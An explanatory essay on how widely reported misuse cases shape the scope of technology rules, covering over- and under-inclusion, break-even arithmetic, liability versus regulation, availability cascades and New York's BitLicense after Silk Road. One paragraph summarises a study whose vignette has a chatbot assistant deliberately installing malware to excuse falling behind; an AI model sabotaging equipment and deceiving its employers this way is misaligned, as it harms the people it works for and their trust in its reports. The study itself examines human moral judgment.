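# How Notorious Misuse Cases Shape the Scope of Technology Regulation

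## What the scope of a rule is and how to judge it

The scope of a rule is the set of people, firms, products and acts that it binds. Governments often write technology rules after a notorious case, meaning a widely reported act of misuse that lawmakers cite as the reason for the rule. Such cases have prompted rules on telephone calls, cryptocurrency, gaming and artificial intelligence. The person or firm at the centre is usually a bad actor, someone who uses a technology to do serious harm, knowingly or recklessly. Many more people and firms make, sell, carry or use the same technology, and most of them harm nobody. Lawmakers can write a rule that binds only the risky few, everyone, or some group in between.

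A case does not determine the scope of the rule made in response to it. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) illustrates this with a dispute that American courts hear often, in which a restaurant chain makes its franchisees buy their napkins and cleaning products from the chain. A court that rules against the chain also announces a rule for other businesses. That rule might cover forced purchases of non-food goods in the food industry, all forced purchases in the food industry, those in markets with a certain structure, or forced purchases everywhere. Whichever the court picks, "the rule will be about all of something", but the napkin dispute fits every one of these categories, so its facts do not determine which one the rule covers. Legislators face the same range of categories, with fewer constraints on which they choose.

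### Six places to put the duty

A rule's target is whatever the rule places its duty on. Six kinds of target cover nearly every technology rule, and road law has examples of each.

| Target | Example from road law |
|---|---|
| A named offender | A court takes away one dangerous driver's licence. |
| A forbidden act | Nobody may drive drunk. |
| A product | No dealer may sell a new car without seat belts. |
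| An intermediary, meaning a firm that stands between offender and victim | A car-hire firm must check a customer's licence before it hands over the keys. |
| A class set by size or capability | Anyone who drives a lorry above a certain weight needs a special licence. |
| The whole category | Every driver must carry insurance. |

These targets differ in how much they burden people who have done nothing wrong. Taking away one driver's licence doesn't affect careful drivers, but it also does nothing about the next reckless driver. The ban on drunk driving applies to everyone but burdens almost no one, because sober drivers already comply. Its weakness is that the police have to catch the act, and they often do so only after a crash. Rules on products, intermediaries, large vehicles or all drivers place some burden on honest people. Lawmakers accept this because a dealer or a hire firm is far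 easier to find and inspect than a drunk driver.

When a rule targets a class, its boundary is normally a threshold, a number above which the rule applies. The threshold for lorries is based on weight, while for technology firms it may be based on revenue, the number of users or the amount of computation used to build a system.

### Two ways to miss

A rule is over-inclusive if it binds parties who pose little or none of the risk it addresses, and under-inclusive if it leaves out parties who do pose that risk. Many rules are both. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows many irresponsible adults to drive.

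Precision is the share of the parties bound by a rule who pose the risk, and low precision means over-inclusion. Coverage is the share of the parties posing the risk who are bound by the rule, and low coverage means under-inclusion. Suppose a town has 40 dangerous drivers, and a new rule takes 100 drivers off the road, 30 of them dangerous. The rule's precision is 30 in 100, or 30%, and its coverage is 30 in 40, or 75%.

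Widening a rule never lowers its coverage but usually lowers its precision. An order against a proven offender has perfect precision but very little coverage if there are many other offenders. A rule for the whole category has perfect coverage, but its precision equals the share of bad actors in the category, which may be one in a thousand or less. Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither number measures. Compulsory motor insurance has very low precision, since most drivers will never injure anyone, yet few people want to abolish it.

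### Why some misfit is unavoidable

Lawmakers care about risk, but officials cannot observe it directly, so they need a feature they can check that tends to go along with it, such as age, weight or speed. Schauer, summarising the theory in his book *Playing by the Rules*, treats every rule as a generalisation of this kind. The justification for a driving age, for example, is that only responsible people should drive, and age is often but not always a good stand-in for responsibility. An official who dropped the age limit whenever it gave the wrong answer would be using it as a rule of thumb. In Schauer's account, a generalisation becomes a rule in the full sense when officials follow it even in the cases it gets wrong. He adds that larger categories are more likely to fit badly than smaller ones, which is a reason for some caution about rules that apply to everyone.

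Better drafting helps less than one might expect. Colin Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* examines an American aviation rule that barred anyone from flying a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. (The title uses "precision" in a different sense, to mean how exactly a regulator words a rule.) The rule's aim, roughly, is that pilots should retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The age limit is easy to understand and apply, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may keep a few who should stop. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" matches the aim more closely on paper, but officials will interpret it differently. Tables that combine blood pressure, eyesight, flight hours and a dozen other measurements might sort pilots accurately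 but would be hard to use.

Adding exceptions to the age limit shifts the problem to the exceptions. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over sixty is vague, while one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. An exception that properly tracked fitness to fly would need the tables again.

Once a rule is in force, officials may find it easier to narrow than to widen. Schauer imagines a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and turning away a bear or a pig widens it. Schauer observes that officials, especially police officers and judges, seem to claim more authority when they widen a rule, but he warns that this impression depends on thinking it worse for officials to use power wrongly than to fail to use it. If he is right about the general tendency, a lawmaker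 in a hurry has some reason to draft broadly and let officials narrow the rule later, but that reason is weaker than it looks. An over-broad rule burdens honest parties from its first day, and Diver points out that arbitrary rules attract a stream of waiver requests, which cost money to process.

How much misfit to tolerate depends on what else the rule has to do. Diver's four considerations, adapted loosely from *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974), are how well people comply, how much over- and under-inclusion results, what it takes to make the rule, and what it takes to apply it. Where offenders can easily hide what they do, as with illegal overfishing, a crisp marker is useful because it makes violations easy to identify. Agencies with crowded dockets also tend to prefer crisp markers. Where a mistaken classification is terrible, as with the death penalty,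 there is pressure to use flexible or intricate rules. A legislature with many members who disagree tends to settle on vague words because its members can agree on them.

### The break-even test

Counting the costs on both sides gives a rough test for any proposal to widen a rule. Widening pays when

*(added bad actors covered) × (share of their harm prevented) × (harm each does)*

exceeds

*(added parties covered) × (compliance cost each).*

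In a hypothetical industry of 10,000 firms, 20 do harm. Complying with the proposed rule costs each firm $20,000, and the rule prevents 60% of the harm done by the offenders it covers. Officials also have a marker that identifies 300 firms, including 15 of the 20 offenders.

A rule that applies only to the 300 firms has 5% precision and 75% coverage. It costs $6 million and prevents 60% of the harm done by 15 offenders, so its benefits exceed its cost if each offender would otherwise do more than about $670,000 of harm. A rule for all 10,000 firms has 0.2% precision and 100% coverage, and it costs $200 million.

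Whether to widen the rule depends on the difference between these two rules. Extending it to the other 9,700 firms costs an extra $194 million and covers five more offenders. Preventing 60% of their harm is equivalent to preventing all the harm from three offenders, so the extension is worth its cost only if the five would each cause more than about $65 million in harm on average ($194 million divided by three).

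| Harm each offender does | Net benefit of the narrow rule | Net benefit of the rule for everyone | Effect of extending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $39 million | –$140 million | –$179 million |
| $30 million | $264 million | $160 million | –$104 million |
| $500 million | $4,494 million | $5,800 million | +$1,306 million |

Extending the rule is plainly a mistake if each offender does $5 million of harm, but plainly right if each does $500 million, even though 9,695 of the 9,700 added firms are innocent and the rule's precision falls sharply. A broad rule can therefore be the correct response to a handful of offenders if each can do enough damage. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that the best speed limit suits the full range of drivers, not just the worst or the best, but they accept that it is sometimes desirable to over-regulate the average case to control rare events with very serious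 consequences.

The $30 million row is the one most likely to mislead. The broad rule, which applies to everyone, has a net benefit of $160 million there, but that is $104 million less than the narrow rule's. The broad rule is better than no rule once each offender does about $17 million of harm, but it is better than the narrow rule only once that harm reaches $65 million. Between those two figures, anyone who compares the broad rule only with having no rule will wrongly recommend it.

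These calculations assume that offenders obey about as well as the 60% figure implies. Suppose instead that honest firms follow the rule but most offenders ignore it, so that it prevents only 10% of the offenders' harm. Honest firms' costs stay the same, so the extension now needs $388 million of harm per offender to break even. At 5% it needs $776 million, so it doesn't break even in the $500 million case. If the offenders ignore the rule entirely, no amount of harm can justify the extension, because the industry pays $194 million and no harm is prevented. The usual statistics can be misleading here, because the regulator can report 99.8% compliance when all 9,980 honest firms comply and all 20 offenders do not.

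Evasion can also favor a broad rule. Offenders who learn what the marker is may shed it, for instance by splitting one firm into several small ones. If five of the 15 offenders inside the narrow rule escape it, its coverage drops to 50%. A rule for everyone would then bring in ten extra offenders, which halves the break-even harm to about $32 million. The case for a broad rule is therefore stronger when the marker is easy to fake than when offenders would have to give up their business to change it.

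There is usually a middle option, and it is often the best one. For example, a second marker might pick out another 1,000 firms, including three of the five missing offenders. Adding those firms costs $20 million, which is worthwhile if each offender does at least about $11 million of harm, far below the $65 million threshold. Much of the practical work of choosing a scope is looking for such markers.

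The test is crude. It treats a dollar of compliance cost as equal to a dollar of harm, whoever bears them, and some people will reasonably object to charging 9,695 innocent firms for the acts of five others even when the rule passes the test. It omits the government's own costs and whatever the public loses when small firms leave the market rather than pay $20,000. It also requires a count of the offenders outside the marker, which people tend to misjudge after a vivid case. That count strongly affects the result, since the break-even harm falls from $65 million to about $6.5 million if there are 50 hidden offenders instead of five.

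### Paying after harm or obeying before it

The rules in the example all bind firms before anything goes wrong. The main alternative is liability, which requires a party that causes harm to compensate the victim afterwards. In one way liability is an ideal answer to the problem of scope. It applies to the whole category, but only those who do damage have to pay compensation, and careful parties pay for little more than their own precautions. Nobody needs a marker to identify offenders, because the harm itself identifies them.

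Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. One is knowledge. A person felling a tree in a back garden knows more about the tree and the neighbour's garage than any regulator could, which favours liability, but a public agency may understand the long-term effects of a chemical better than the firm using it. Another is administrative cost, where liability has an underlying advantage because courts have nothing to do until somebody suffers harm. The other two favour regulation, because the party that causes harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued.

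In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into equations. A party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

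*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *y* is the party's assets and *q* is the chance that the victim sues. A party cannot pay more than it owns, so it ignores any harm beyond *y* and discounts the rest by the chance that it won't be sued. A firm with $1 million in assets that could do $100 million of harm, and that has a 50% chance of being sued, will take the care appropriate to a $500,000 accident.

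Regulation avoids this weakness, since a firm must meet the standard regardless of its assets, but has a different one. Shavell's regulator knows how risks vary across the category but cannot tell which party poses which risk, so it sets a single standard, and the best one is whatever would suit the average party. Parties with below-average risk then take too much care, and parties with above-average risk take too little. This is a form of over- and under-inclusion in which the rule covers everyone but requires too much of some and too little of others.

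In Shavell's numerical example, whether liability or regulation does better depends on the parties' assets and their chance of being sued. Each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, spread evenly over that range, and the best uniform standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for parties who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those who would cause more. If each party has assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing suit, liability alone does better than the standard alone, and it still does with assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, the standard does better. In the general version of the model, regulation also does better when the parties in the category pose similar risks, because a single standard then fits nearly all of them. A category in which most members are harmless and a few are extremely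 dangerous is nearly the opposite case.

In many cases the best policy combines a standard with liability. In the example's first setting, where parties have $80,000 of assets and face a 90% chance of suit, adding liability lowers the best standard from $86.12 to $70. The standard then makes only parties who would do less than about $13,000 of harm take more care than they otherwise would, because the threat of a lawsuit already pushes everyone else above it. With $70,000 of assets and a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and 50%, liability is too weak to help, and the best standard returns to $86.12.

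The same logic applies to how many parties a rule binds. In the invented industry, the 9,700 firms outside the narrow rule can still be sued. If the five offenders among them have money and are easy to trace, and the threat of a lawsuit already prevents half of their harm, the extension can prevent only the other half, so its break-even point doubles to about $129 million per offender. If they are broke or anonymous, liability prevents nothing and the figure stays at $65 million. The case for a broad advance rule is therefore strongest where the offenders beyond the marker cannot pay or cannot be found, which fairly describes many people who misuse technology on purpose.

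An offender whom victims cannot trace after the harm may be just as hard for a regulator to trace before it. Shavell assumes in his model that every party must meet the standard before it can operate, and he claims in a footnote that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in any essential way. That seems right if evasion is more or less random. It seems much less right if the most dangerous parties are also the most likely to evade, since the rule then binds everyone except the people it is meant for, and the arithmetic of the ignored rule applies. Advance rules work on such offenders only where they have to use a service that somebody else controls, such as the phone company that connects the call, the exchange that converts the coins or the platform that hosts the account. Unlike the offender, these companies have a known address and money to lose.

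## How one notorious case comes to stand for a whole category

The break-even test requires a count of the offenders whom officials cannot already identify, and lawmakers usually make that count just after a notorious case. Schauer and Zeckhauser think this is a bad time to do it. They argue that policies are general, that the cases lawmakers hear about are unusually extreme, and that people assume what they easily recall is typical, so the resulting rule is broader than the case justifies. Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others.

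### From the case to the rule

Schauer and Zeckhauser themselves call the point about generality banal. An officer who stops one driver for doing 47 miles per hour on Main Street performs an action, while an instruction to stop everyone who drives faster than 40 is a policy, so whoever writes it has to know about all the driving it will affect. For a ban on phoning at the wheel, Schauer and Zeckhauser would want to know how many drivers own phones, how many use them while driving and how, how many accidents result, how hands-free calling and texting will change all this, and what a ban would alter at what cost. A lawmaker who has studied one terrible crash knows almost none of this.

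The crash is also unlikely to be an ordinary one. Most events never cause a dispute, most disputes never become lawsuits, most lawsuits settle, losers accept most verdicts, and few appeals end in a published opinion. Ordinary cases are more likely to drop out at every stage. A tobacco company might settle two dozen claims, accept defeat in a dozen more, and appeal the one in which the smoker ignored especially obvious warnings. The effect compounds across stages. If one event in 100 is extreme and each of the five stages lets extreme cases through at twice the rate of ordinary ones, extreme cases make up about a quarter of those that reach the end.

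News editors and campaigners influence which cases legislators hear about. People drink billions of hot drinks a year without injury, but the one that became famous was the McDonald's coffee that led to a large jury verdict. Legislative hearings increasingly feature victims instead of experts, and competent advocates choose sympathetic ones. The political scientist Martin Gilens documented this kind of selection in American reporting on poverty. Newsmagazines showed too few of the elderly and working poor, who attract the most sympathy, and too many unemployed adults of working age, who attract the least. The magazines and television news also overstated the share of poor people who were Black, and Americans who overestimated that share were more likely to oppose welfare.

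The psychological explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who has just heard about a fatal rattlesnake bite will tend to overestimate how many people die from snakebites compared with bee stings. Judges are further limited because they must decide the case in front of them, and that task narrows their attention to the facts it requires. Schauer and Zeckhauser regard the distortion as nearly unavoidable when courts make policy but as only a growing tendency in legislatures, which can study whatever they like before they vote.

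They describe the result by comparing a policy to a beam of light and the case to an object in its path. The rule should apply to the situations in the object's shadow, which share the features that mattered in the case. A famous case seems to cast a bigger shadow than it does, so lawmakers extend the rule into the penumbra, the half-lit margin where situations resemble the case only in part. In the invented industry of 10,000 firms, the 300 firms with the marker are in the shadow and most of the other 9,700 are in the penumbra. The image doesn't help anyone decide which features matter, which was the whole difficulty in the napkin dispute.

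### Sullivan, Megan and Brady

The main example from the courts is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. Four years earlier, civil rights leaders had placed an advertisement in the newspaper criticising the treatment of demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000, although the errors in the advertisement were mostly trivial and it was doubtful that his reputation had suffered. The Court sided with the newspaper and ruled that any public official suing for libel must show, with "convincing clarity", that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

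That rule also protects a local paper that wrongly accuses an official of stealing public money, which Schauer and Zeckhauser consider a much more typical dispute. They say that the rule has virtually eliminated such suits in the United States and that no other country has adopted it. They accept that it may be the best rule, but they argue that the Court would almost certainly have written a different one if a typical case had reached it first. That claim is plausible but impossible to check.

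Schauer and Zeckhauser's example from legislatures is the spread of laws named after victims. Megan's Law, which lets communities know when a convicted sex offender moves in, began in New Jersey in 1994 after a neighbour murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka, though they credit California with the first version. The Brady Law, a federal gun-control act, is named after James Brady, the press secretary whom a gunman severely wounded while trying to kill President Reagan. Gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence, so an attempt to assassinate a president is not a typical case.

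The Brady Law may still have the right scope. Its background checks apply to people who buy guns from licensed dealers, and its supporters could defend that choice without mentioning Brady. A notorious case can win votes for a law whose content is based on knowledge of ordinary crime. Naming statutes after such cases is good evidence that the cases get laws passed, but weaker evidence that they determine whom the laws bind.

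Schauer and Zeckhauser also warn that lawmakers may write a rule for events that resemble the famous one when most of the harm takes some other form. Such a rule is misdirected and under-inclusive. So a vivid case can make a rule too narrow, too broad or both.

In a footnote, the two authors acknowledge the irony of relying on "available and potentially unrepresentative examples of unrepresentativeness". This limitation matters because they don't count how often case-driven laws or other laws overreach. Their examples show that the mechanism exists, but not that it usually prevails. Experiments have at least tested the psychological step.

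### What the experiments found

In the classic test, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a vivid story about one woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, a Changing Minds web page, they told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group neither. The story lowered readers' opinion of welfare equally in all three cases, according to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook figure drawn from the study. The researchers got a similar result with a filmed interview in which a prison guard seemed either humane or brutal. Viewers' opinions of prison guards in general shifted towards the one they had watched, even when they had been told he was unusual.

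In the study, labelling a case as rare did not stop it from influencing people's views of the whole category, and this is the important finding for lawmaking. Legislators may hear a witness concede that a case is rare, and believe it, yet still let the case colour their view of everyone else in the category. However, the study measured opinions just after people read a story or watched a film, which is quite different from choosing whom a statute should bind.

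Giving people the actual odds may not help much either. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments on probability neglect. In one, people said how much they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people said how much they would want to be paid to face a painful but harmless electric shock, and they asked for about as much for a 1% chance of the shock as for a certain one. If people respond to frightening misuse the same way, correcting their estimate of the number of offenders may not change the rule they want.

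Recent research suggests that people are especially likely to judge machines as a group. In 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, more than 3,000 online participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. They generalised an AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised a human official's failure to other officials.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) extended the question from mistakes to wrongdoing. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and kept working. Readers of the sabotage story rated assistants of the same kind, chatbot or human, as more likely to act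 immorally and less deserving of moral concern. The effect was about the same for chatbots as for people.

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. Participants thought less of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but they did not think less of humanity when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are, because AIs are an outgroup. The participants rated moral character and did not choose rules, but the result gives some reason to expect that a notorious case involving AI will come to stand for a wider category than a comparable human case.

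Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, had people play an economic game in which a teammate treated them unfairly, then let them spend their own money to reduce that teammate's payout. Players punished an identified teammate more harshly than an unidentified one, even though they learned nothing meaningful about the person from the identification, and their reported anger accounted for the difference. This helps explain why lawmakers may want to punish a notorious offender harshly, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would restrict anyone else.

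Later studies often found the reverse, with people more lenient towards identified offenders. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, describes such experiments, including cases of littering, breach of contract and alleged sexual harassment. Blanke and Twardawski think the results differ because Small and Loewenstein's players were victims, while the people in the lenient studies were bystanders, who may start to understand an offender once he becomes a particular person. They designed an online experiment about pickpocketing to test this idea. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, approved the design for a journal platform before any data existed, though one reviewer urged caution because recent literature has "highly contested" such effects.

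The better-known finding, that people give more help to a named victim than to an anonymous one, has held up less well. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the published studies in 2024 and found strong evidence that there is no effect on average, and several other teams have failed to replicate the finding. Campaigners may still be right that a victim's name helps to pass a law, but this research is now weak support for that claim.

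Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut (2017) point out in *Law and Identifiability* that legislators normally write rules for unidentified people, while judges deal with identified ones, so the two may produce different law from similar facts. A notorious case gives legislators a named offender to consider too. If Blanke and Twardawski's idea holds up, legislators might go easier on that offender when they think as bystanders, but a hearing full of victims encourages them to see the offence from the victims' side, where knowing the offender's name seems to make people harsher.

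All of these experiments used ordinary volunteers who read short stories or played small games. Legislators have staff, statistics and time, which might protect them from the same errors, but that may not matter much if their voters lack the same protection. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe a "two-level game" in which legislators may recognise that a law is somewhat misdirected but feel they have no choice but to answer public outrage, and a law that honours a victim is the easy way to do so. On that account, legislators who want to keep their seats can pass an overbroad rule without sharing the public's mistake.

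### How the belief spreads

One person's misjudgement must spread through the population before it can produce a statute. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes a self-reinforcing process that usually starts with a striking event. People voice a belief about the event. The more often others hear the belief, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, so more people voice it. Two motives drive this availability cascade, and people can act on either while behaving sensibly.

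The first motive is to learn from others. Most people know little about most risks, so they infer the truth from what others appear to believe. Economists have a simple model of how this can go wrong. Suppose lawmakers take turns saying whether a danger is common or rare. The two are equally likely at the start, and each lawmaker has a private hint that is right two times in three. Each hears the earlier speakers and follows the private hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two speakers both say "common", the third should agree even with a hint of "rare", because two hints outweigh one. Every later speaker is in the same position, so no speech after the second adds any information.

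In this model, the whole chamber agrees on the wrong answer one time in five. If 101 lawmakers voted on their private hints without listening to each other, the majority would almost never be wrong. The model also assumes that the early speakers have separate sources. After a notorious case, they have probably watched the same news report, so their agreement gives little more evidence than one hint, and listeners who count it as two will follow them on even weaker evidence.

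The other motive is fear for one's reputation. People say what seems acceptable to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. After a shocking crime, a legislator who doubts that the proposed rule should cover everyone may still vote for it, because opposing it looks like indifference to the victim. Colleagues cannot easily tell sincere votes from prudent ones, so they may treat both as evidence that the rule is sound, and the two motives reinforce each other.

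Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and find them in government, the media, charities, business and households. Their motives may be selfish, altruistic or mixed. Corporate campaigners publicise very large punitive damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Environmental groups cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical waste dump, to win support for tighter regulation.

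A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include both McCarthyism and the struggle for Black civil rights, and they think such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-neglected problems. They therefore propose remedies that mostly leave the public to form its own views, giving civil servants more insulation from sudden demands for new rules and everyone easy access to scientific information about risks.

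### What the misjudgement does to the break-even test

In the invented industry, five of the 9,700 firms without the marker are harmful. Suppose a vivid case and the talk that follows convince lawmakers that the number is 100. Each offender does $5 million of harm, and the rule prevents 60% of it. Lawmakers expect that applying the rule to all 9,700 firms will prevent $300 million of harm at a cost of $194 million, for a net gain of $106 million. It actually prevents $15 million of harm, for a net loss of $179 million.

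People can make this mistake without believing anything extreme. A hundred offenders among 9,700 firms is about one in 100, and five is about one in 2,000. Most people would call either number "a few", so a legislator who overestimated the number of offenders twentyfold could still honestly tell a hearing that nearly all firms behave well. At this level of harm, any estimate of 65 or more makes the extension look worthwhile.

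### When a single case is good evidence

How much one case should change the estimate of how many firms offend depends on how it came to light. Suppose inspectors visit 100 of the 9,700 firms at random and find at least one offender. The chance of that is about 5% if the industry has five offenders and about 65% if it has 100. The discovery is therefore about thirteen times as likely if the problem is common, and lawmakers should take it seriously even if it involves only one firm. Newspaper reporters, however, look for the worst firm in the whole industry. They may well find a shocking one whether there are five offenders or 100, so a newspaper scandal is weak evidence of how many there are.

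The same reasoning applies to the long-neglected problems that Kuran and Sunstein discuss. If regulators had never looked for a certain kind of misuse, their low count was not good evidence that it was rare. The first notorious case can then justify raising the estimate somewhat, though the estimate is still a guess.

A notorious case is usually better evidence about how much harm one offender can do than about how many offenders there are. If a single firm has done $500 million of damage, then damage on that scale is possible, which lawmakers may have doubted before. This can justify a broad rule. Suppose that one of the five hidden offenders would do as much damage again and the other four would do none. Preventing 60% of that harm is worth $300 million, which is more than the $194 million cost of binding everyone. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept over-regulating the ordinary case in this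 situation. But the justification depends on a second such offender being among the 9,700 firms and on the rule restraining it, and the first offender's notoriety is not much evidence of either.

### The bad-apple error

Lawmakers can also err in the other direction by treating a widespread problem as one person's crime. If 100 of the 9,700 firms are harmful but lawmakers believe only five are, they will reject the extension and forgo the $106 million it would have gained. Worse, they may punish only the one offender everybody has heard of.

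The facts of a case don't determine how people will interpret it. In July 2009 a police sergeant in Cambridge, Massachusetts, arrested the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates at his own house after a passer-by reported a possible burglary. Some commentators took the arrest as an example of racial profiling by the police. Others saw an elitist attack on a respected officer who taught colleagues how to avoid profiling. Schauer and Zeckhauser cite the episode because both men were so unrepresentative, but it also shows that the same event can represent a whole institution to some people and a personal quarrel to others.

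The second experiment by Manoli and colleagues suggests one reason why people readily see a human offender as a bad apple. Readers held Ezal's sabotage against AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not against humans in general when Ezal was a human. When a person uses an AI system to commit a crime, people may blame whichever of the two the story puts first. Firms in the same trade as the offender have an interest in putting the person first.

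Some offenders depend on a rare skill or an unusual position of trust, so removing them removes most of the danger. Others exploit a gap that anyone in the category could use, such as a service that never checks who its customers are, and that gap remains after the offender goes to prison. Lawmakers can often tell which kind they are dealing with by asking what the offender needed and how many other people have it.

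A random check can also support the bad-apple reading. If inspectors visited 400 of the 9,700 firms and found no offenders, there would very probably be fewer than 100 in total, because with 100 offenders the inspectors would find none less than 2% of the time. Even at $20,000 a visit, the check would cost $8 million, while an unnecessary rule would cost $194 million a year or more. The check works only if inspectors can recognise offenders when they visit, which is easier with missing safety equipment than with fraud.

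## Who turns a notorious case into a rule: cryptocurrency after Silk Road and FTX

Lawmakers respond to a notorious case while it is in the news. They rarely order random checks, and they usually act on proposals written before the case happened. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account of Washington, officials notice problems, specialists draft solutions and the political mood shifts, all largely independently. When these three processes come together, often after a crisis, a policy window opens briefly, and specialists present proposals they have worked on for years as the answer to what has just happened.

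In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied crises he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful, and known to the public and to officials at about the same time. He found that American earthquakes prompted more sustained policy debate than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby. A shocking event therefore most helps people who are already organised. Their draft largely sets the scope of the rule, because nobody else has time to write one.

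### What firms want from the scope

Much of the cost of a licence is the same whatever the size of the firm. If a licence costs $100,000, a firm with 100,000 customers pays $1 per customer, and a firm with 2,000 pays $50. An established firm can therefore gain from a rule that binds everyone if the rule drives out its smaller rivals. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from the same rule "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them.

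A firm whose industry is under attack urgently needs to keep the offender's reputation from spreading to everyone else. Describing the offender as an exception does this, and it implies that the response should come from prosecutors. The same firm can still ask for a licence that every competitor must obtain. Cryptocurrency firms have taken both positions, sometimes in the same document.

### New York's licence

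Silk Road was an online market where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. The FBI arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, and closed the site in early October 2013. In June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, created a licence for virtual-currency businesses, known as the BitLicense.

The department had begun its work before the arrest. Its superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, opened an inquiry on 12 August 2013, and *New York Considering Virtual Currency Regulations* (2013), a bulletin from the law firm Orrick, mentions 22 subpoenas that the department had reportedly sent to bitcoin companies the week before. In a speech quoted in Brave New Coin's *Lawskys’ Farewell*, Lawsky recalled that he had not heard of Bitcoin until that year, when his chief economist brought it up in connection with a banking crisis in Cyprus. Silk Road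 gave him a better reason to act. The law firm Perkins Coie (2013) reported that his notice of 14 November cited Ulbricht's arrest and announced a hearing on whether to issue "BitLicenses".

Lawsky said at the January 2014 hearings that it was "simply not worth it" to allow crime for the sake of innovation. The witnesses did not dispute this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Virtual Currency Roundup* (2014), they unanimously argued that New York could suppress crime and encourage the industry at once, and the department seemed to accept that a regulated American industry would achieve both. After that, the debate was almost entirely about the terms of a licence rather than whether to have one.

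The rules that the New York State Department of Financial Services proposed in July 2014 were only partly about crime. According to Jones Day's *New York State Department of Financial Services Proposes Comprehensive Bitcoin Regulations* (2014), their official purpose was to protect consumers and keep virtual-currency businesses sound. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, had collapsed that February after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins. The draft's capital and computer security requirements were much better suited to preventing that kind of failure than to stopping a drug market.

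The department received thousands of comments, which Orrick says were mainly about how far the rule might reach. It published a heavily revised draft in February 2015 and the final rule on 3 June. Under the final rule, a firm needs the licence if it deals with New York or its residents and transmits, stores, exchanges or trades virtual currency for customers, or if it issues or controls a currency. Shops that accept bitcoin and people who invest their own money do not need one. In a speech quoted in ATM Marketplace's *Final BitLicense rules released* (2015), Lawsky also excluded "students or other innovators" who write software and hold no customer funds. The comments helped keep the rule aimed at intermediaries, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) found the industry largely disappointed by how little else had changed.

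The application fee was $5,000, a small part of the real cost. A licensed firm also had to hold whatever capital the superintendent required, employ a compliance officer, check its customers' identities and submit to examinations. The exchange Bitstamp estimated that its application cost about $100,000, including staff time and lawyers. Kraken, another exchange, left the state in August 2015, saying the licence would cost more than its New York customers were worth, and the local business press counted at least ten departures that summer. Circle, a payments company, received the first licence in September 2015, and Coinbase received one in January 2017. By mid-2020 the department had approved about two dozen firms, counting those with equivalent trust charters. There is no good count of the firms that never applied.

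These numbers fit the idea that a broad licence protects the firms that can afford it, but not all of those firms had asked for one. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, warned in 2014 that the first draft would force his company to turn New Yorkers away. The final rule included a conditional licence meant to lighten the burden on start-ups, as JD Supra's *The NYDFS Finalizes Its BitLicense* explains, but the department gave the first one to PayPal, in 2020.

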